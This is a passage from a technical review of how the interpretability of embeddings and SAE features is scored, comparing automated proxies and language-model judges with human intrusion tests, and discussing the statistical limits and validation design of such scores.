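Scores like these are only as good as the embedding that supplies the similarities. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, give a clear case of a judge that is too weak. They trained SAEs on a small language model, SmolLM2, and devised a method called example embedding scoring. For each feature, a program embeds a set of short texts that activate it, a set that does not, and a new text of each kind. It then calculates, for the new activating text,

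Δ = mean cosine similarity to the activating texts − mean cosine similarity to the others

It does the reverse for the new text that does not activate the feature. The score is an AUC based on these differences, so 0.5 again means chance. The method is very fast because the judge was a sentence-embedding model with 22 million parameters.

Most embedding scores were close to 0.5, and they reached only 0.64 to 0.70 even for the texts that activated a feature most strongly. People could tell many of the same features apart well, and their results on an intrusion test with whole texts correlated with the embedding scores at only 0.48. When a large language model took the same test, its results correlated with people's at 0.84. With 56 features, the true correlation for the embedding scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.66, which is still clearly lower than the language model's.

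Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model represents the text as a whole, while the feature often depends on a single token. They had marked the active tokens, but an off-the-shelf embedding model is unlikely to interpret the marks correctly. Even with a model that captured meaning better, a feature for words that start with S would score badly, though anyone could name it, because words like "short", "seven" and "sugar" have little in common except their first letter.

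Klindt and colleagues argue in a later paper that similarity also depends on context. Given apple, orange and android, someone thinking of fruit would pick android as the intruder, and someone thinking of operating systems would pick orange. People can usually work out the relevant context from the full set of examples. A fixed table of pairwise similarities doesn't account for that context, so the researchers conclude that scores based on such pairs are insufficient.

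### Groups that people can learn and describe

Researchers can test whether people can learn a group, instead of asking another model whether it makes sense. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) did this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* for two networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. One network, SeLa, sorts images into 3,000 groups as it learns. The other, MoCo, only produces vectors, so they divided those into 3,000 groups with K-means.

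In the learnability test, a person sees ten random images from a group and then two new ones, and picks the one that belongs. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike the forced-choice tests of single units, this test samples the group at random, so it covers typical members as well as extreme ones. The researchers tested ten groups in each of seven ranges of purity, a measure of how closely a group matches one ImageNet label:

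purity = 1 − (entropy of the labels in the group) / (logarithm of the number of labels)

When the wrong image came from anywhere outside the group, people scored 72% for SeLa and 90% for MoCo at purities of 0.3 to 0.4, and between 94% and 100% in every higher range, compared with 99% on ImageNet's own categories. A group with a purity between 0.5 and 0.6 contains as much variety as one spread evenly over 16 to 32 labels, yet people recognised its members about 97% of the time. A score based on ImageNet labels would therefore understate how easy such groups are to understand.

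When the wrong image came from the most similar other group, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, even for groups that matched a single label almost perfectly. This comparison is close to what the silhouette measures, since b also refers to the nearest other group. People could tell what the images in a group had in common, but not where the group ended. The networks had three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, so many groups were probably fragments of a category that people would keep whole.

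The describability test replaces the ten images with a short description. Accuracy was usually slightly lower with descriptions written by people than with images, but it was higher for SeLa's least pure groups (84% versus 72%), some of which consisted of blurry or grainy pictures. "Low quality photo" explains such a group better than ten unrelated examples do. Descriptions that a program chose from automatic captions worked nearly as well as those written by people, and they captured some differences that the ImageNet labels miss, such as indoor versus beach volleyball.

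### Predicting the groups from concepts

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) uses a list of concepts instead of people so that it can compare dozens of networks. Its reverse probe predicts an item's group from the item's concepts, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a concept from the item's vector. The groups are easy to predict if they follow concepts on the list.

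The method divides the vectors into K groups with K-means, then trains a linear model to predict each image's group from all its labels at once. The score is the mutual information between the two:

I = H(group) − H(group | concepts)

The first term is the entropy of the groups, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about an image's group once its concepts are known. The program estimates the second term from the linear model's prediction error on new images. A poor model makes this estimate too large, so on average the method underestimates the information.

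With three groups, an ideal predictor gives A the maximum score of ln 3, or 1.10, because "animal" fully determines the group. In C, an animal could be in the group with cat and bus or the one with apple and dog, so the remaining uncertainty is ln 2 and the score is 0.41. With six groups, one for each word, both embeddings score 1.10, because the group identifies the word and the word determines the category. More groups can only raise the information, and with too many, the score no longer depends on how the embedding arranges its items. Laina and colleagues therefore use the same K for every network they compare.

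Reverse probes can also recognise combinations of concepts. For example, an embedding might place red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four tight groups at the corners of a square, with the two red groups diagonally opposite. No straight line then separates red from blue, so an ordinary linear probe for colour does no better than chance. But each group matches one combination of colour and shape, so a reverse probe given both can predict the group.

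The researchers applied the method to ImageNet with K set to 1,000. They used classifiers trained on other datasets to label objects, scenes, materials and textures that ImageNet's own labels don't cover. The resulting ranking was similar but not identical to the usual ranking by classification accuracy. Among ResNet-50 networks, DINO had higher classification accuracy than MoCo-v3 (75.3% against 74.6%) but lower normalised information (68.7 against 71.5). Methods that form groups during training generally scored higher than others of similar accuracy, which makes sense because the test measures how well items form groups.

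The extra labels helped to explain some groups. For instance, two groups matched the label "French horn" and became easier to tell apart once the labels also recorded whether a person was present. As with the selectivity scores, a group can score badly merely because its concept is missing from the list. The labels also come from models, so labeling errors affect the score, although the researchers expect this noise to be small.

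### Gradual and circular features

Everything so far assumes that concepts divide items into separate sets. But age and temperature change gradually, and days of the week and the angle of an object are cyclic. An embedding that represents such a concept perfectly has no gaps, yet k-means will divide it into as many groups as requested. If k-means cuts an evenly filled circle into twelve equal arcs, their average silhouette is about 0.5, which could easily be mistaken for moderate evidence of real groups.

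*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel et al., 2026) proposes a property that suits such data better. In a coherent representation, the items that activate a feature lie close together, which sparsity alone does not ensure. If the data form a circle, each feature covers one continuous arc of it. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a head-direction cell fires when an animal faces within a certain range of angles.

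Coherence requires a table with no negative entries. For each feature, the program calculates the average position of the items, weighted by the squares of their values on that feature, and then how far the items spread around it:

spread = Σ vᵢ ‖rᵢ − centre‖²

Here rᵢ is the row of item i and vᵢ is its weight. The program repeats the calculation for rows, so that the features active for one item must also be similar to each other. A second requirement is that every item has a feature centred near it and every feature has an item that depends on it. The training loss, COH, penalises the worst violations of both requirements.

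In one experiment, the researchers trained autoencoders on images of a handwritten 6 rotated to 72 different angles. To test whether a feature preferred one range of angles, they treated each image as an arrow pointing in the direction of its angle θ, with a length equal to the feature's activation c:

MRL = ‖Σ cᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)‖ / Σ cᵢ

The result is 1 if the feature is active at only one angle and 0 if it is equally active at every angle. With COH, every feature scored above 0.5, compared with 63% of features under an L1 penalty and 44% with no penalty. Sparsity does not explain the difference, because the L1 features were sparser, with 20% active per image against 33% for COH. However, a cut-off of 0.5 is lenient, because a feature that is equally active over an arc of 217° would score just above it. The average for COH was 0.88, which corresponds to an arc of roughly 100° for a feature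 that is equally active across its arc.

Coherence does not determine which structure the features follow. With images of both 3s and 7s, some training runs gave each digit its own circle, while others merged the two into a single circle that did not distinguish the digits. Both solutions were equally coherent. Adding an L1 penalty reliably kept the digits apart but made reconstruction less accurate.

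The researchers also applied COH to the word table of a small language model with 2,000 words and 256 dimensions. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether the top ten words of each dimension shared a category. It accepted 88 dimensions on average, and none in a table whose only constraint was non-negativity. The model's accuracy at filling in missing words hardly changed (52.4% against 53.3%). Gaukstad and colleagues advise treating the judge's exact numbers with caution. Many of the accepted dimensions were also near-duplicates. In one run, the shared category for eight of them was years. Such duplication is natural when overlapping features cover a region, and is another case of the complexity tax described earlier.

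Like the silhouette without labels, coherence can't tell A from C, which have the same small spread in every column.

### Splitting the space in two

A space can also score well by dividing into two groups that are far apart, whatever they contain. Suppose we move the animals in A ten units along a new axis. Treating vehicles and fruit as a single group now gives a silhouette of 0.93, while the three true categories score 0.89. Choosing the number of groups by the highest silhouette would therefore combine vehicles and fruit.

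Training can lower a penalty on spread without making any cluster better organised inside. Gaukstad and colleagues divide their measure of spread by the square of the average distance between items, so that the size of the numbers does not matter. They found that COH could "cheat" by separating the vocabulary into two clusters, such as verbs and everything else, and pushing them apart, which raises the average distance and so lowers the penalty.

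To fix this, they also calculate the loss locally. In each training step, the program samples 1,024 words and picks five at random. For each of the five, it takes the 128 nearest words and the 32 features most active on them, and calculates the loss for that small table alone. Pushing verbs further from other words does not change the distances within a neighbourhood made up only of verbs, so it does not lower the loss there. The program introduces these local tables gradually as the embedding becomes more coherent, because neighbourhoods mean little before then.

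A similar correction works for the silhouette. In the example with the distant animals, recalculating it for only the four other words gives 0.84 for separating vehicles from fruit, the same as before the animals moved.

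## Whether the scores agree with people

Unlike formulas for sparsity or compactness, a language model can take account of what the words in a table mean, so it can replace a person in an intrusion test and answer thousands of questions cheaply. Its score is still a proxy, useful only if the features that are easy for the model are also easy for people.

### Language models take the intrusion test

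*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) compares GPT-3.5 with three human judges on a word intrusion test. The test covered the 512 columns of a word2vec table and 512 new columns derived from it by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA rescales the table and then finds axes along which the values are least like a bell curve, so it changes the axes without adding information. Each question showed four words from one end of an axis and one intruder. On average, the human judges found the intruder for 31% of axis ends with word2vec and 42% with ICA. GPT-3.5 found it for 28% and 46%, so ICA scored higher with both.

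The percentages for GPT-3.5 and for people are not comparable. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so the researchers asked it each question five times with the words in different places and required at least three correct answers. Guessing at random each time would pass about 6% of these questions, compared with 20% for a person who guesses once.

Ranking two tables correctly is weak evidence about individual features. Paulo and Belrose therefore had people and language models judge the same features of the SmolLM2 SAEs from the last section. Each question shows five passages of 32 tokens, and the judge has to find the intruder. Four passages activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Marks show the active tokens in the four passages and about the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, so the number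 of marks doesn't reveal the answer. A feature's score is the share of questions the judge gets right, averaged over ten levels of activation. Guessing would give 20%.

In the 2025 preprint, which covers 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The version that Paulo and Belrose published at ICLR 2026 covers 105 features and has nearly the same results (64% and 0.83). People scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

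This is good evidence that a language model can sort features roughly as people do, but the people were Paulo and Belrose, who designed the test and know far more about SAEs than most users. On 40 features that two people judged, their scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each person answered only three to five questions per feature.

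The language models' scores mostly correlated more strongly with each other than with people's scores. In the larger study, Claude's scores correlated at 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B's and 0.90 with QwQ 32B's. The models may share tendencies that people don't have. But noise in the human scores could also explain the difference, because it lowers any correlation with them. People answered 10 to 20 questions per feature, so a typical score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

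Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, did much worse. It found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with people's. A much stronger judge could also be a problem, because it might recognise patterns that people miss and rate a feature as interpretable when no person could make sense of it. Paulo and Belrose found that people usually did better than the language model, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not have this problem. Today's models are far more capable, so each new judge needs to be compared with people again.

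Paulo and Belrose also used the test to see whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In this version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If features were simply on or off and each stood for one concept, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, so most features can't be that simple. A name chosen from only the strongest examples may therefore fit the weaker ones badly.

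### Scoring through a written explanation

Most automated evaluations of SAEs add a step that uses two language models. The first reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. The second uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. In "simulation", it predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. In "detection", it predicts whether a text activates the feature, and in "fuzzing", whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

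A low score can mean that the feature is hard to understand, that the first model described it badly, or that the second model misread the description. Paulo and Belrose also object that people may understand a feature even if they can't express its meaning in a few words.

Explanation-based scores can also be too high for a polysemantic feature if the description simply lists its concepts. For the first column of embedding C, the description "cats and buses" predicts the active words perfectly, so the column gets a perfect score even though its two words have nothing in common. In an intrusion test, the same column has no clear odd one out.

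The type of question seems to matter more than whether there is an explanation. Across the 105 features, human intrusion scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores, 0.75 with a language model's intrusion scores and only 0.48 with detection scores. The correlation for the fast example embedding score rose from 0.42 to 0.78 once Paulo and Belrose had trained a larger embedding model for the task. SAEBench's automated interpretation score, usually called autointerp, is based on asking which texts activate a feature, so it is closest to detection, the method that agreed least with people.

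### What an agreement figure can hide

Several recent papers check their language-model judge against people and report high agreement. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce feature splitting and absorption, used GPT-5-mini to predict activations from descriptions. Its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Two judges agree most of the time if nearly every answer is "no", so the match rate can be high even when the correlation is noticeably lower. Both figures would fit a set of yes-or-no answers in which only about 6% were "yes".

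Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that interprets SAE features and scores its own interpretations. Two researchers judged whether the interpretations of 40 features were plausible, and one agreed with the agent on 38 of them and the other on 37. But they were judging interpretations the agent had already selected. People can find a description plausible without being able to work it out from the feature's examples, so this is an easier test than intrusion.

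*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports enough detail to show how much a single figure can leave out. In it, a language model and a panel of three psychologists each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model kept | 103 | 183 |
| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The paper emphasises that the model kept 75% of the features the psychologists kept, but the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the features the model kept. The two agreed on 70% of all candidates, whereas a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the psychologists on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.31. The model is useful for shortening the list, and the researchers have a psychologist check its results. Without that check, its count of valid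 features would be about twice the psychologists'.

### How topic coherence lost its validation

A score can agree with people when researchers introduce it and stop doing so when they apply it to new models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, found this with topic coherence, the kind of score that Subramanian and colleagues used to tune SPINE. The most common version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two words occur near each other in a large collection of text:

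NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and they occur together in 0.5%, their NPMI is 0.74. If they occur together only as often as chance would predict, their NPMI is 0. A topic's coherence combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

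After studies validated coherence, researchers largely stopped asking people to judge topics. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that claimed their neural topic models produced better topics than earlier methods, and none included a systematic test on people. The studies that validated coherence used older kinds of model.

To see whether the validation still held, they trained one older model (LDA) and two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, keeping the version of each model with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowd workers judged each tested topic, either in an intrusion test or by rating on a three-point scale how well its top words went together. The neural model D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, with LDA second. People spotted the intruder more often in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's higher, and both differences were much smaller than the difference in NPMI.

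This is partly because NPMI is high for obscure topics made up of rare technical words that always appear together. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo" and "otc". Its NPMI was 0.56, but people gave it an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A topic with the words "city", "mayor" and "governor" had an NPMI of 0.09, and everyone found its intruder. When judging LDA topics, people were familiar with most of the words over 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for D-VAE. Leaving out answers from people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results, but coherence still exaggerated the differences between models.

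The correlations between coherence and human scores for individual topics were all positive and statistically significant, at about 0.3 to 0.5 for most versions of the coherence score. Correlations like these would justify using coherence to flag bad topics, but can be too weak to show which model is better. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Among the pairs of sets whose coherence differed significantly, 19% to 48% had no significant difference in human scores, depending on the version of coherence and the data.

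The same could happen to the proxies for embeddings. A score that works for dense word vectors may not work for SAE features, especially once researchers have used it to select the SAEs.

### Features of a random network

A score should also depend on what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and scored them mainly by fuzzing.

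The random copies often scored about as well as the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that a similar score could distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

Random networks can have readable features because their input already has structure. The word "dog" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the random weights preserve much of this information. An SAE can then learn a feature for "dog", which is easy to describe and predict. Suppose a vector x is a mixture Dz of a few active features z. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which mixes the same features along new directions. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector every time a token occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

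Trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to many different tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. This spread does not measure interpretability, because it is also high for a feature that responds to unrelated tokens.

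Heap and colleagues did not test people on these features, but people would probably understand many of them, so the similar scores don't show that the judge disagrees with people. A feature for the word "dog" is easy to read even in a network that has learned nothing. A high average score can therefore come from features that are easy to read but trivial, and is not evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned.

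### The audit of SAEBench

Randomising the SAE instead of the network gives a different baseline. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2b and made a version with random weights but almost the same L0. Its autointerp score was 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the real SAE. The score separates the two, but random features still reach about 0.7, which might look respectable on its own. Chanin also shuffled the real SAE's decoder, so that each feature had the wrong direction, and the score stayed at 0.790. Autointerp depends only on when features are active, so it does not measure whether their directions are right.

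These checks are part of an audit of six scores in SAEBench. In one test, each score was measured five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The variation between runs determines how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single measurement of each to show which is better. This difference is 0.016 for autointerp and 0.083 for one version of targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which is almost as large as the TPP score itself (0.094).

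A second test tracked the scores during SAE training. A third used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these data and compared each score with how closely an SAE's directions matched those of the true features.

TPP and spurious correlation removal (SCR) both failed. TPP switches off the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than of others. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance because all the doctors in its training data were men. It then switches off the features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

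When these tests switched off 500 features, both scores got worse as training went on. At the usual setting of ten features, TPP did not correlate with the true quality of the SAEs (−0.03). SCR did better at that setting (0.65), but an SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.64.

Sparse probing, which detects labelled concepts from a few features, did better. Its scores correlated with true quality at between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE had room to represent. The most reliable score in the audit was a variant called sae-probes, which uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five. Even so, it did not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 measurements differed between variants by clearly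 more than random variation. Two of the seven came from sae-probes.

Chanin could not run the third test, which compares scores with known features, on autointerp or RAVEL. Autointerp, the score that comes closest to measuring human understanding, needs texts for a language model to read and a meaning for it to describe. The artificial features have neither, because they are just directions in space. RAVEL requires a real language model whose answers it can change. Only a comparison with people could fill the gap for autointerp, and the audit included no tests on people.

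### What predicted human scores across six networks

Colin and colleagues did have extensive human data, from the localizability and semanticity tests described earlier. They looked for properties of the six vision networks that correlated with the results. The table gives the correlations for the main properties.

| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
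| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained alignment (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Image classification accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation accuracy | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Locality is how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of an image. Coarse-grained alignment is how well a network matches people's judgments of similarity between very different things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine-grained alignment concerns small differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. Locality and one of the two measures of coarse-grained alignment correlated significantly with all three human scores. Task performance and fine-grained alignment did not correlate significantly with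 any of them.

The result for locality makes sense, because a feature that is active on a dog's ear gives people something definite to look at. It is also the study's only result that involves sparsity. Colin and colleagues applied Hoyer's measure to the heatmaps, so locality here means how sparse a feature is across the locations in an image. A very local feature could still be active in every image.

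The study did not test the other kinds of sparsity or dimensionality. Every SAE kept 38 features active at each image location, so sparsity in the usual sense did not vary. All had 7,680 features except the one for the smallest network, which had half as many. Among single units, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no clear link between sparsity and human accuracy.

Six networks are also too few to settle much. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r across n cases is to convert it to

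z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.84 gives a z of 1.22. The table shows the 95% range after converting back.

| Study | Cases | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained alignment and localizability | 6 networks | 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
| Claude and human intrusion scores | 56 features | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

The same correlation is therefore strong evidence in one study and weak evidence in the other. Colin and colleagues collected thousands of responses, which make each network's score more precise but don't increase the number of networks beyond six. Their paper calls 0.84 a rank correlation, but the individual scores in an extended abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, show that it is an ordinary correlation. The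 rank correlation is 0.77.

With so few networks, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The main analysis included 27 correlations, and after a strict correction for that many tests, only the one between locality and plausibility would clearly remain significant.

The nonsignificant results for task performance are just as uncertain. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but all six correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy are negative. The 95% range for the correlation between classification accuracy and localizability is −0.93 to 0.54. The data are compatible with no relationship and with more capable networks being much harder to interpret.

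### Whether interpretable features are useful for steering

People often want to understand features in order to control a model. Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's internal vectors as the model generates text, to move the text towards that feature's concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering.

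They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820. They used each SAE's autointerp score as the measure of its interpretability. To measure steering, they had a language model give each altered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

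The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, but not significantly different from zero at 320 and above. So interpretability is somewhat useful for predicting steering, at least when few features are active. A weak link is not surprising, since autointerp does not use the directions that steering uses.

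Wang and colleagues then selected features by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Using the features with the largest effects raised average steering scores from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40. An SAE's improvement had almost no correlation with its interpretability (−0.07), and the researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is wider among the most effective features.

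This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the study measured improvement as a percentage of the SAE's original score. An SAE that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 improves by only 100% but steers better. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which left less room for large percentage gains. A direct test would correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection. Language models also produced both the interpretability and steering scores, so the study does not show whether features that people understand are better for steering.

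### Designing a sound validation

A convincing test of a proxy would fix its exact formula and settings before anyone collects human data. Otherwise, researchers can try many versions and report the one that happens to fit. In Hoyle and colleagues' results for topics from Wikipedia, the correlation between coherence and intrusion scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.39, depending on the version of the coherence score and the text used to calculate it.

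The next step is to draw features at random from all those in the embedding or SAE. Selecting features that have high variance, strong effects or attractive examples could make the proxy look better or worse than it is. Examples of each feature should also span its full range of activation. If very high and very low values of the proxy are rare, researchers can oversample features from both ends and correct for the oversampling in the analysis.

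The judges should be people who did not develop the method. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that their comparisons needed at least 15 judges per topic, more than the three who answered each question about SPINE. Researchers should include some questions that show uninformative examples instead of the feature's strongest ones, as Colin and colleagues did, to measure how well people do without understanding the feature. If language models also judge, models from several developers should answer the same questions as the people, and researchers should report agreement beyond chance for each.

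Two baselines would help to show what the proxy measures. One is a random rotation of the same embedding, like the step from A to B, which should lower both the scores people give the axes and any proxy for readable axes. The other is a network with random weights. People may still understand many of its features, and if they do, a proxy for readability should be high there too. But to claim that they have found learned concepts, researchers would have to show that the trained network does better than this baseline in some other respect, such as how abstract its features are.

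The number of cases needed depends on what the proxy is for. Estimating a correlation of about 0.5 between a proxy and human scores to within 0.1 takes roughly 220 features. At the $3.60 per unit that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for GoogLeNet, that would cost about $800, or about $2,400 with both baselines included. If the proxy is meant to rank whole networks or embeddings, each one counts as a single case. A correlation of 0.84 would need 17 of them, instead of six, for its 95% range to start at 0.6.
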